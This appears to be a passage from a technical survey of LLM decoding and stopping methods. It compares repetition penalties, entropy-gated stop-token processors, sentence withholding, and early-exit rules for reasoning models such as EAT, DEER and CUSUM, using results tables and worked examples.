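They also did not compare the LZ penalty with DRY, so there is no evidence yet about which works better. Their two models were larger than those on which Chen and Wang found losses from DRY, and both tests require only a short final answer, either a whole number or a letter. MATH-500 often requires a model to copy a long expression into its final answer, which might expose errors that these tests missed.

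### Combining sequence and token penalties

DRY exempts newlines and colons, so a weak multiplicative penalty, which applies to them, can act where DRY can't. In Weidmann and colleagues' short outputs, adding a multiplicative penalty of 1.05 to DRY made almost no difference: the average suffix-extension rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B was 5.9% with DRY alone and 6.1% with both. Chen and Wang found a much larger effect on structured outputs of up to 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many of 360 outputs per model looped until they reached the limit and what share of the requested items the models produced.

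| Method | Qwen3-4B: loops | Qwen3-4B: items | Llama-3.1-8B: loops | Llama-3.1-8B: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRY | 31 | 40.5% | 32 | 71.5% |
| DRY and multiplicative 1.05 | 13 | 47.4% | 5 | 67.0% |
| DRY-C | 0 | 38.2% | 0 | 73.1% |
| DRY-C and multiplicative 1.05 | 0 | 46.8% | 0 | 72.6% |

If a program offers only standard DRY, adding the multiplicative penalty removes most of the remaining loops but makes Llama-3.1-8B's output somewhat less complete. DRY-C leaves no such loops, but adding the penalty still helped Qwen3-4B produce more of the requested items and raised its share of valid JSON from 31% to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing. Combining DRY with the multiplicative penalty didn't restore the models' ability to copy text on request either. In the stricter test of 160 attempts, Qwen3-4B succeeded 31 times and Llama-3.1-8B 12 times.

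## Ending an answer by the model's uncertainty

A stopping rule determines only where the text ends, unlike a repetition penalty, which changes the words a model writes. How well an entropy threshold works as a stopping rule depends on how much the entropy of one token indicates about the whole answer.

### What entropy indicates in ordinary prose

High entropy means that many tokens could plausibly come next. This can happen because many words would fit or because the model lacks a fact it needs, and an entropy threshold can't distinguish the two. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) contrasts the prompts "Barack Obama went to the White" and "My name is". Entropy is low after the first because almost all the probability goes to one word, and high after the second because thousands of names would fit. Entropy would also be high if a model had to give the year of a battle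 and hadn't learned it.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured how well entropy picks out invented names, dates and citations in the output of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In short answers to trivia questions, the AUC was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.84 for the 70B model. In long answers it was only 0.65 to 0.74, and with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items, entropy caught 24% to 30% of the invented ones. They also tried semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. It did no better in long answers.

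Entropy is very low in a loop because the next token becomes nearly certain as the text repeats. If that token has a probability of 0.998 and one other token has the rest, entropy is about 0.014 nats. In reasoning models, however, a burst of high-entropy tokens often comes shortly before a loop, according to *Circular Reasoning* (2026).

Very low and very high uncertainty are both bad signs, at least on average. In *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) measured GPT-2 XL's next-token entropy on human-written Wikipedia text and defined a normal band of 1.5 standard deviations around the mean. Across decoding methods, texts repeated themselves more when entropy fell below the band more often (a correlation of 0.96), and had less in common with the real continuation when it rose above the band more often (−0.93). But these correlations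 compare decoding methods, not individual answers. Entropy also varies so much from one token to the next that Arora and colleagues had to average it over several tokens to see the pattern.

A threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. In the same study, the normal level ranged from about 2.6 to 3.9 nats, depending on the model and the kind of text. Chat models have far lower values. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that training a model to follow instructions could reduce its effective number of choices at the start of an answer from 12 to 1.2, or from 2.5 to 0.2 nats. The number usually fell further as the answer continued, so a fixed threshold that suits the first page may not suit the tenth.

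### Stopping on high or low entropy

A rule that stops on high entropy assumes that the model has run out of things it can state with confidence. It can't end an established loop, because entropy there is close to zero. A rule that stops on low entropy can end a loop, but it may also cut off a familiar quotation, a long name or a line of code, where the next token is predictable for good reason. (Reasoning models are a separate case, because a program can measure their certainty about the final answer.)

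Low entropy therefore needs supporting evidence. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts how many steps in a row the top token's probability stays above a set threshold, and combines this count with measures of how varied and how compressible the recent text is. It also requires signs that the model has stopped producing anything new or is repeating its last few tokens. When these conditions are met, the program deletes the repeated stretch from the model's stored context and lets the model continue, rather than ending the answer.

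A published rule may not specify whether high or low uncertainty ends the answer, so this is worth checking. For example, He and colleagues included "Entropy-Based Stopping" in their VOLTBench comparison but described it only as using predictive uncertainty to decide when to end.

High entropy has been a poor predictor of factual errors in prose. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write 500 short biographies and checked every fact. The texts tended to start with correct facts and continue with wrong ones, so stopping earlier should have helped. But across 4,516 sentences, average entropy was barely correlated with accuracy.

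Spataru and colleagues had more success with a rule that ended the text as soon as the stop token ranked among the five most likely tokens. This raised the share of facts that were correct from 45% to 58%, but also removed 57% of the correct facts. Extending the rule to the top ten tokens raised the share to 70% and removed 81% of the correct facts. Because stopping earlier improves accuracy by itself, they compared methods only where the methods produced about the same number of facts.

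### The entropy-gated processor

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, tested a rule that combines high entropy with length. Their entropy-gated processor adds a bonus to the logit of every stop token and changes nothing else:

z′ = z + 1.1 × g × ℓ × m

- g is the entropy gate. It is 0 up to an entropy H of 0.05 nats and 1 from 0.6 nats. In between, it equals (H − 0.05) / 0.55.
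- ℓ is the length ramp. It is 0 up to a token position t₁ and 1 from a later position t₂. At position t in between, it equals ((t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁))^1.5.
- m is the margin, the gap between the highest logit of all and the highest logit of a stop token.

The ramp depends on how long the model's answers usually are. A companion paper from the same group, *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026), places the ramp's two ends near the 25th and 50th percentiles of answer length. Its code example uses 253 and 405 tokens.

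Suppose the best token has a logit of 20 and the best stop token 8, so the margin is 12. With a ramp from 253 to 405, the processor gives these results:

| Position | Entropy (nats) | Bonus | Stop token's new logit | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 10.3 | Continues |
| 350 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 14.7 | Continues |
| 400 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 20.6 | Stops |
| 450 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 14.0 | Continues |
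| 450 | 0.6 | 13.2 | 21.2 | Stops |

The stop token wins when the bonus exceeds the margin, that is, when 1.1 × g × ℓ × m > m. The margin cancels, which leaves the flip condition

1.1 × g × ℓ > 1

Once the ramp is complete, ℓ is 1 and g must exceed 1 / 1.1, or 0.909. The gate reaches that value at an entropy of 0.05 + 0.909 × 0.55 = 0.55 nats. Before then, the answer can end only in roughly the last 6% of the ramp, and only if entropy is higher than 0.55 nats. In the experiments, the earliest possible ending was between tokens 377 and 396, depending on the model.

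An entropy of 0.55 nats is not unusual. Two possible next words with probabilities of 76% and 24% produce it, even if they are synonyms. The cancelled margin is a more serious problem, because only the margin reflected how close the model was to ending the answer on its own. Without it, the processor stops at the same place whether the stop token scores 2 or 40 below the top token. Spataru and colleagues' rule at least doesn't end the answer until the stop token is a plausible choice.

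### Why the output is always a prefix

Under greedy decoding, the processor can only cut the original answer short. At the first step, the context is the same with and without the processor. Since the processor raises only the logits of stop tokens, the token with the highest logit is either the one the unmodified model would choose or a stop token. If it is a stop token, the answer ends. Otherwise both versions append the same token and have the same context at the next step, where the argument applies again. The output is therefore always a prefix of the unmodified answer. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size. With sampling, the model has no single unmodified answer, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

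Alyosify and colleagues first included two other terms that could change the wording of an answer. One penalized repeated three-token sequences, and the other penalized tokens similar in meaning to earlier ones. The repetition term made answers longer, and the similarity term changed only 12 of 24,021 choices. They set both to zero before the main test.

That test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chat models, with greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 tokens. They tuned the processor on 16 questions and kept the other 64 sealed until every setting was final. They also fixed in advance how much the answers could lose on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity between two texts. All three models stayed within those margins:

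| Model | Tokens saved on the sealed test | First answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.9% | 35 of 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 32 of 64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.6% | 35 of 64 |

A closer look at Mistral-7B on 17 prompts showed that the processor removed new information instead of redundancy, though its results would count as a success by the usual standards. In 4,724 steps, it changed eight choices, each time to a stop token. Seven of the eight cuts fell in the middle of a sentence. The cuts removed 56 sentences, all of which contained new information, and none of the 12 redundant sentences in those answers.

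In a typical case from the companion paper, Mistral-7B wrote 618 tokens when asked for five examples of how politicians use the base rate fallacy. With the processor, the answer ended after 390 tokens, in the third example, with the words "By focusing on the new jobs created after the tax cut,". BERTScore penalizes such cuts only lightly because the remaining text matches the original word for word.

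### The truncation baseline

A fair test of any shortening method compares its output with the truncation baseline, which is the unmodified answer cut to the same length. If a method reduces a 600-token answer to 400 tokens, the shorter answer has to retain more of the original content than the first 400 tokens of the original do. This comparison needs no additional generation, and it distinguishes methods that choose what to leave out from methods that only stop sooner. The entropy-gated processor exactly matches the truncation baseline, as the proof implies.

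Alyosify and colleagues tested 23 families of training-free methods against this baseline. The methods included instructions to be concise, beam search and lookahead, choosing the best of several answers, deleting clauses or sentences afterwards, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal values in a chosen direction. Without being told which sentences mattered, none of the methods selected content better than truncation. Some tied with it, while others produced answers to a smaller question or substituted different content. Steering, for instance, retained fewer than half of the names and other entities in the original answers.

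One explanation is that the models couldn't recognise their own redundancy. When asked which of their sentences were redundant, they scored an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. When Alyosify and colleagues supplied the correct labels, the models acted on them perfectly. But even a perfect choice of sentences would have beaten truncation by only about 0.02 in BERTScore recall, which reflects how much of the original remains, because there was little redundancy to remove.

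The survey measures content against the original answer, so any omission counts as a loss. A user who wants a short answer may prefer one rewritten without minor points. The companion paper tested this with 330 questions on the same three models, using Microsoft's Phi-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 10. The paper added a check that lets the processor stop only at the end of a sentence or a closed block such as a code listing, and an instruction to give a complete answer within about 200 words.

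| Method | Tokens saved | Answers cut off | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Processor alone | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Processor with sentence check | 19.8% | 0.3% | 8.22 |
| Instruction alone | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Processor, check and instruction | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

Truncating the original answers to the length of the full combination's answers gave a rating of only 6.46, or 6.82 after trimming them to the last complete sentence. However, the truncated answers retained 58% of the original content, while the combination's answers retained only 37%. Whether truncation is a good choice therefore depends on whether the aim is to preserve the original answer or to give a good short one.

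Almost all of the combination's saving came from the instruction. Adding the processor and the check increased the saving by only 2.3 percentage points and left the rating about the same. The processor was more useful for Mistral-7B, where the instruction alone saved 17.5% and the combination saved 23.1%. For someone who wants shorter answers, it makes sense to try the instruction first.

An answer can also end with a complete sentence and still omit something the user asked for. Phi-4 flagged such omissions in 22.9% of the combination's answers, compared with 12.6% of the unmodified ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Phi-4's labels for missing content agreed poorly with those of human readers.

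### Withholding sentences that follow from earlier ones

Since the models couldn't identify redundant sentences, Alyosify and colleagues gave the task to a separate program. Their method, ELIDE, needs no training of the language model but uses two small additional models. It checks each sentence or similar short span as soon as the language model has finished it:

1. One of the small models compares the new sentence with those already shown to the reader. If none is similar enough, ELIDE shows the sentence.
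2. Otherwise, the other small model estimates whether the two most similar earlier sentences entail the new one, meaning that it must be true if they are.
3. If the estimated probability is at least 0.5, ELIDE hides the sentence from the reader, unless a safeguard applies. One safeguard protects code and tables, and another protects sentences that contain a new number or name.

The hidden sentence stays in the language model's context, so the model writes the same answer as it would without ELIDE. ELIDE therefore saves reading time but adds 2.4% to 2.9% to the time needed to generate an answer.

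Alyosify and colleagues first tried ELIDE on 24 new prompts per model. It removed only 0.9% to 2.2% of the text, but it never did worse than truncation on any answer it shortened. They read all 40 omissions and found most of them harmless. For example, ELIDE dropped "Use a comfortable mattress and pillow", which followed a similar sentence about bedding.

In a larger trial with 670 public prompts, ELIDE again scored well on every automatic measure. The researchers then read 936 of the omissions and judged that 59% had removed needed content or damaged the answer's form. In a list of names, ELIDE kept "It is a unisex name" under one name but hid the same sentence under others. It also hid "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na", which was the answer, because the sentence resembled the question. In songs, it removed repeated choruses. A language model used as a second judge rated about nine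 in ten of the harmful omissions as recoverable from the remaining text.

Raising the entailment threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 removed most of the saving but left the harmful share at about 60%. Two identical sentences entail each other even if "it" refers to a different name in each, so the small model was most confident in the cases where the omission was wrong.

The second version compares a sentence in a list only with earlier sentences in the same list item. It also ignores similarity to the question and leaves verse, scripts and dialogue unchanged. On two new sets of prompts, the researchers read 363 omissions and found that 37 (10.2%) were harmful. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 13.7%, above the 10% limit they had set beforehand for calling the method safe. In the larger of the two tests, this version removed only 0.96% of the text, a small saving for that rate of harmful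 omissions.

### Larger models and longer answers

All of the evidence on the processor and ELIDE comes from one research group, whose members also labelled the omissions. The main experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Further tests could overturn the survey's result, though not the prefix proof. If a larger model could identify its own redundant sentences well above chance, choosing what to omit might work. Outside readers might also judge the omissions differently.

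Longer texts may also contain more repetition to remove. In ordinary answers, 2% to 6% of sentences restated earlier ones. The share was 12.5% when Alyosify and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and generated long answers again, but the second version of ELIDE still removed only 1.34% of the text. They didn't test texts of several thousand words.

Loops are the only excess text that cutting an answer short can remove without losing useful content. In tests with two small base models without instruction training, the processor removed 68% to 77% of the tokens when a model looped, and none of them were useful. Truncating the output at the same length worked equally well, so the entropy gate added nothing there either.

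## Ending a chain of reasoning early

In a reasoning model's output, an end-of-thinking token separates the reasoning from the answer. Unlike cutting prose short, cutting the reasoning short loses nothing if the answer has already settled. The program can check this by prompting the model for its answer partway through the reasoning. Ending the reasoning based on such a check is called early exit.

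Reasoning models often continue long after their answer has settled. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) had models answer 128 times after each paragraph of their reasoning. The share of correct answers often stopped rising early, sometimes within the first 10% to 20% of the token limit. The answer settles later on hard problems. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, uncertainty about the answer dropped sharply about a third of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and just over halfway through on hard ones.

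### Asking for the answer midway

Most early-exit methods follow the same procedure:

1. The model writes until it reaches a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break, a fixed number of tokens or a word like "Wait".
2. The program appends a probe to the text. The probe is the end-of-thinking token, a phrase such as "Final answer:", or both.
3. The program reads the probabilities of the next token, or lets the model write a short trial answer.
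4. If the result meets the stopping condition, the model writes its final answer. Otherwise the program removes the probe and the model continues its working from the checkpoint.

The probe is essential. When Wang and colleagues measured entropy at paragraph breaks without it, the values were noisy and had no clear relation to accuracy. They suspect that this entropy mainly reflects whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to begin a new one.

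Inserting the end-of-thinking token doesn't guarantee that the model stops reasoning. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) analyses such false endings. If a model keeps reasoning in its answer, it uses up some of the tokens it appeared to save, so a fair count of the saving has to include the answer.

### Entropy after the end-of-thinking token

EAT, short for "entropy after" the end-of-thinking token, needs only one extra token's worth of computation per checkpoint. At each paragraph break, the program appends the probe and calculates the entropy H of the next token over the whole vocabulary:

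EAT = H(next token | question, working so far, probe)

On problems that the model can solve, this value usually starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where accuracy does. The rule therefore waits for a stable value instead of a low one. It keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, both starting at zero, and updates them at each checkpoint:

M ← (1 − α) × M + α × EAT

V ← (1 − α) × V + α × (EAT − M)²

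Wang and colleagues recommend an α of about 0.2, which makes roughly the last five paragraphs count. The reasoning stops when V, corrected for its starting value, falls below a threshold δ. A smaller δ requires more stability and uses more tokens.

The tests of EAT used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination), EAT matched the accuracy of a fixed token limit for every question while using 12% to 22% fewer tokens. These figures don't measure how much EAT saves compared with letting the model finish, and they come from replaying one stored chain of reasoning per question, with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

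For GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the main results cover only questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. On the full set, which includes harder questions, EAT did no better than a fixed limit. When a model can't solve a question, its entropy often never settles, so EAT uses the entire allowance. On some other questions, accuracy fell as the model kept reasoning, and EAT stopped too late to prevent this.

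EAT needs only the text of the reasoning, so a different model can calculate it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model worked as the monitor for the 70-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues also used a local Qwen3-4B model to end reasoning early in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which provided its reasoning text but not its token probabilities. That test covered only eight questions, and many services don't show the full reasoning.

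A single token can't indicate much about a long answer. In a 200-line program, the first token may be nearly certain while the algorithm is still undecided. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that code may need a longer probe.

### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, reads more of the answer. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, proposed pausing where the model is about to change direction, for example at the word "Wait", and having it write a complete trial answer. If the answer's T tokens have the probabilities p₁ to p_T, its confidence is

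C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Wang and colleagues give this formula. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) instead describes an ordinary average of the token probabilities, which usually gives a similar value. The reasoning ends if C exceeds a threshold. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) set this threshold to 0.9 when it reran the method.

Averaging over tokens can hide uncertainty about a single important token. Suppose a trial answer is a ten-token expression in which nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a minus sign, has 0.5. The whole expression has a probability of only 0.46, but C is 0.92, so a threshold of 0.9 would end the reasoning while the sign is still uncertain.

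In the 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues tested DEER on 11 reasoning models and 10 benchmarks. On average, it shortened the reasoning by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. Stopping early can raise accuracy because a model sometimes reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

The confidence score may not be enough by itself to decide when to stop. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3 models give high probabilities to wrong trial answers. To guard against this, the original DEER set-up also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking token itself after the trial answer. Without that requirement, DEER was the least accurate of the variants tested on MATH-500. A variant that checked only for the end-of-thinking token did better.

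HALT-CoT, a related method, stops reasoning when the entropy over possible answers falls below a threshold. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), it saved 15% to 30% of the tokens on GSM8K and kept accuracy within about 0.4 points of full reasoning. However, GSM8K consists of school math problems, for which long reasoning is least necessary.

### Agreement between trial answers

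A program can also stop the reasoning when the answer stops changing, without using probabilities. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) introduced Dynasor, a system that runs reasoning models and includes a rule of this kind. In the version that Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) tested in *TERMINATOR*, the program inserts a sentence every 64 tokens in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer, and the model fills in a value. The reasoning ends once eight successive trial answers agree, so the answer must stay the same for at least 448 tokens.

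This rule works even without access to token probabilities. Its weakness is that an early guess can also be stable, particularly in a multiple-choice test with only four possible answers. In Nagle and colleagues' test on GPQA, Dynasor kept only 28% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and reduced its accuracy from 58.0% to 41.7%.

A stricter version samples many trial answers at the same checkpoint and counts the distinct ones. Wang and colleagues found that this worked well only with at least 16 answers per checkpoint, and generating them used far more tokens than early exit saved.

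### Average entropy of a first attempt

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, let the model finish a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens before deciding whether it should continue. At each token of the attempt, the program takes the 20 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and calculates the entropy in bits. It then averages over all T tokens:

H_mean = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

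If the average entropy is at or below a threshold, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model refines its answer in up to three more steps of the same maximum length. The standard threshold is the average entropy of correct first attempts, which Sharma and Chopra estimate from 5 to 10 examples. This is cautious because roughly half of the correct attempts will be above the threshold, so the model will refine them anyway.

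The paper tested its stopping rule with GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA. It reported savings of 27% to 51% with no loss of accuracy. However, for Qwen3 on AIME 2024, one table gives a saving of 43% and another gives 24% for the same rule. The accuracy result also needs caution. As the paper describes the evaluation, it still used the results after all four steps to score questions that had been stopped early, so it can't reveal mistakes that the later steps would have corrected.

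Entropy also did not separate correct from wrong answers in Llama 3.3 70B, a model without specialised reasoning training. Its entropy averaged 0.242 bits on correct GPQA answers and 0.255 on wrong ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### How a brief dip causes a wrong exit

A rule that acts on a single low reading can stop at the wrong moment. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the correct answer is 84, and the program collects a trial answer at each of nine checkpoints.

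| Checkpoint | Trial answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 90 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 84 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 84 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 84 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 84 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 84 | 0.07 |

At checkpoint 3, the model has just finished a calculation that leads to 72, so the entropy of its next token is low. If it continues, it checks the result and finds a mistake, and the entropy rises again. A rule that stops when entropy falls below 0.2 nats ends the reasoning at checkpoint 3 and returns 72, before the model finds the mistake.

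Requiring two matching answers leads to the same mistake, but requiring three stops the reasoning at checkpoint 7 with the correct answer. EAT's variance rule with δ = 0.001 also doesn't stop at the dip, because entropy has just changed sharply. But after checkpoint 6, it would need more than 20 further checkpoints to stop, since the variance falls by at most 20% at each one.

Such dips appear to be common. When Xu and colleagues classified the chains that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for AIME 2025, 63% showed signs of confidence and later became uncertain again, 36% stayed confident after the first sign, and 1% never showed any. In the chains that became uncertain again, DEER reduced accuracy from 55.6% to 41.0% and Dynasor to 46.9%. These accuracies don't fit the paper's main results, where the same model solved only 41% of the problems overall, so the ranking is more trustworthy than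 the exact numbers.

### Stopping as change-point detection

Xu and colleagues treat the end of useful reasoning as a change point, the moment when a series of measurements begins to follow a different distribution. In their account, answer entropy follows one distribution, f₀, while the model is exploring and another, f₁, after it has settled. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina offer some support for this view in *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning*, where they found that a model's confidence in an answer often rises in one sudden jump instead of gradually.

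Every 128 tokens, the program has the model write a trial answer and averages the entropy over its tokens. It then applies CUSUM, a method from the 1950s whose name is short for "cumulative sum". Each entropy reading Hᵢ gives a piece of evidence

Zᵢ = ln(f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ))

which is positive if the reading is more typical of a settled answer and negative if it is more typical of exploration. The program keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

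Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

It ends the working when S reaches a threshold h. To apply this to the invented chain, suppose that readings fall into three ranges with these frequencies:

| Entropy | While exploring (f₀) | After settling (f₁) | Evidence Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10% | 80% | +2.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 30% | 15% | −0.69 |
| Above 0.8 | 60% | 5% | −2.48 |

The dip at checkpoint 3 raises S to 2.08, but the high reading at checkpoint 4 returns it to zero. At checkpoints 6, 7 and 8, S rises to 2.08, 4.16 and 6.24. With h = 6, the program stops at checkpoint 8 and returns 84.

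If the model never settles, CUSUM is guaranteed to run for an average of at least e^h checkpoints before it stops by mistake. For h = 6, that is 403 checkpoints, or about 52,000 tokens. The proof assumes that f₀ and f₁ are known and that successive readings are independent. But in practice, Xu and colleagues estimate both distributions from 100 chains, and neighbouring readings share most of their text. They cite a result that this kind of detector still works with dependent readings, but it doesn't preserve the exact bound.

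The thresholds don't come from the bound either. Tuning h on validation problems gave 35, 65 and 125 for the three models, and with h = 35 the guarantee would already exceed 10¹⁵ checkpoints. The high values serve as a safety margin, because accuracy keeps improving for about 20 checkpoints after entropy drops. By the paper's formula, they delay the exit by about 40 to 95 checkpoints, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, which explains why the savings are modest.

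The main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Averaged over the models and tests, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 | – |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 | 9.1% |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 | 8.7% |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 | 10.1% |

CUSUM lost 1.3 points of accuracy, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the other methods, and saved slightly more tokens. Waiting for sustained evidence clearly helped on these tests, but a saving of 10% is much smaller than one might expect given how early answers settle. The paper's abstract gives a saving of 11.1%, which is the figure for Qwen3-14B alone.

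### A trained classifier for comparison

TERMINATOR, a method by Nagle and colleagues, trains a small classifier without changing the reasoning model's weights. At every token, the classifier uses the model's internal values to predict whether the final answer has already appeared in the reasoning. The reasoning ends when at least six of the last ten predictions are positive.

To train the classifier, Nagle and colleagues collected about 110,000 chains per reasoning model and used another model to find where each chain first reached its final answer. This took an estimated 1,416 GPU-hours. They calculated that if the classifier cut tokens by 30%, it would save that much compute over about 200,000 prompts with 16,000 tokens of reasoning each.

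The table compares the methods by their average results on MATH-500, AIME 2025, HumanEval and GPQA. "Length" is the average share of the reasoning that each method kept.

| Method | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: length | Ministral-3-14B: accuracy | Ministral-3-14B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| DEER | 64% | 78% | 51% | 75% |
| Dynasor | 71% | 52% | 80% | 75% |
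| TERMINATOR | 80% | 69% | 83% | 64% |

TERMINATOR lost about 2 points of accuracy on both models and removed about a third of the reasoning. Its training data included earlier AIME problems and other material similar to the tests, which gave it an advantage over methods that need no training. When Nagle and colleagues trained a version for Qwen3-8B only on programming problems and tested it on GPQA, it kept 96% of the reasoning. The classifier may therefore save very little on unfamiliar tasks. Each reasoning model also needs its own classifier, and Nagle and colleagues tested only models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

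### Thresholds that don't transfer

As with prose, an entropy threshold doesn't carry over from one reasoning model to another. In Sharma and Chopra's study, correct GPQA answers from GPT-OSS 20B averaged 0.864 bits of entropy. Wrong answers from Qwen3-30B averaged only 0.558 bits, so the GPT-OSS threshold would accept most of them. The right threshold also depends on the task. For Qwen3, it was 0.244 bits on AIME 2024 and 0.403 on GPQA. Sharma and Chopra concluded that each combination of model and dataset needs its own threshold.

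CUSUM transfers somewhat better between tasks, since Xu and colleagues used one threshold per model on all three main tests. They also applied Qwen3-4B's threshold to two new kinds of task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia, CUSUM saved 12.3% of the tokens and lost 0.85 points. On a LiveCodeBench task that involves predicting a program's output, it saved 9.6% but lost 4.3 points, so the threshold still needs to be tested on new tasks.

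The same method can also give very different results in different studies. For Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, Nagle and colleagues found that DEER reduced accuracy from 79.9% to 27.6%, while Xu and colleagues found a drop from 71.7% to 68.9%. A likely reason is that the version Nagle and colleagues describe checks only the average token probability and omits DEER's second condition. Their version also cut the working by 26%, compared with 8% in Xu and colleagues' study. Results also vary by model family. In Nagle and colleagues' tests, DEER left Qwen3-14B's HumanEval score unchanged at 96.9% but reduced Ministral-3-14B's from 97.5% to 20.5%.

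Poor results may have causes other than the stopping rule. In Xu and colleagues' test, Dynasor lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on GPQA from 38.4% to 19.3% while reducing token use by only 3.4%. That accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a problem with the format of the final answers may have contributed.

### Confident mistakes and hard problems

All these signals measure whether the answer has settled, but a model can also settle on a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues split DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME 2025 chains by whether they had settled on a right or a wrong answer. CUSUM saved 20.4% of the tokens in the wrong chains without correcting any mistakes. It saved 13.0% in the right chains, but turned about 4% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Its guarantee limits how often the program stops before the model has settled, not how often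 the answer is wrong.

A rule that stops too readily reduces accuracy most on hard problems, where the model has more chances to find a plausible wrong answer before the right one. With Qwen3-8B, Nagle and colleagues' version of DEER lost 11 points on MATH-500 and 53 points on AIME 2025. TERMINATOR lost less than 1 point on MATH-500 and 5 points on AIME 2025. An average over mostly easy questions can therefore hide large losses on hard ones. When choosing a threshold, it makes sense to include problems that the model solves only after long reasoning and to report accuracy on them separately.

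### The cost of probing

Probes take time, so a 10% saving in tokens doesn't make the answer arrive 10% sooner. Xu and colleagues timed the methods on AIME 2025. The accuracies and token counts in that test match those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Method | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Dynasor | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| CUSUM | 19.3% | 16.9% |

Dynasor's frequent trial answers cancelled out most of its gain from stopping early. EAT's probe needs much less computation. Wang and colleagues found that it took less than 0.1 seconds with 8,000 tokens of reasoning, while generating one full answer took more than 50 times as long. On MATH-500 with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, EAT performed about as well as DEER's confidence score calculated over five tokens, with a fifth of the computation. TERMINATOR slowed Qwen3-8B's token generation by 10.8%, but it shortened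 the reasoning enough to reduce the average time per MATH-500 problem from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

### Token probabilities in quantized models

Quantized models store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that strong quantization makes reasoning longer and less accurate. Some of the errors came from overthinking, which early exit could in principle prevent.

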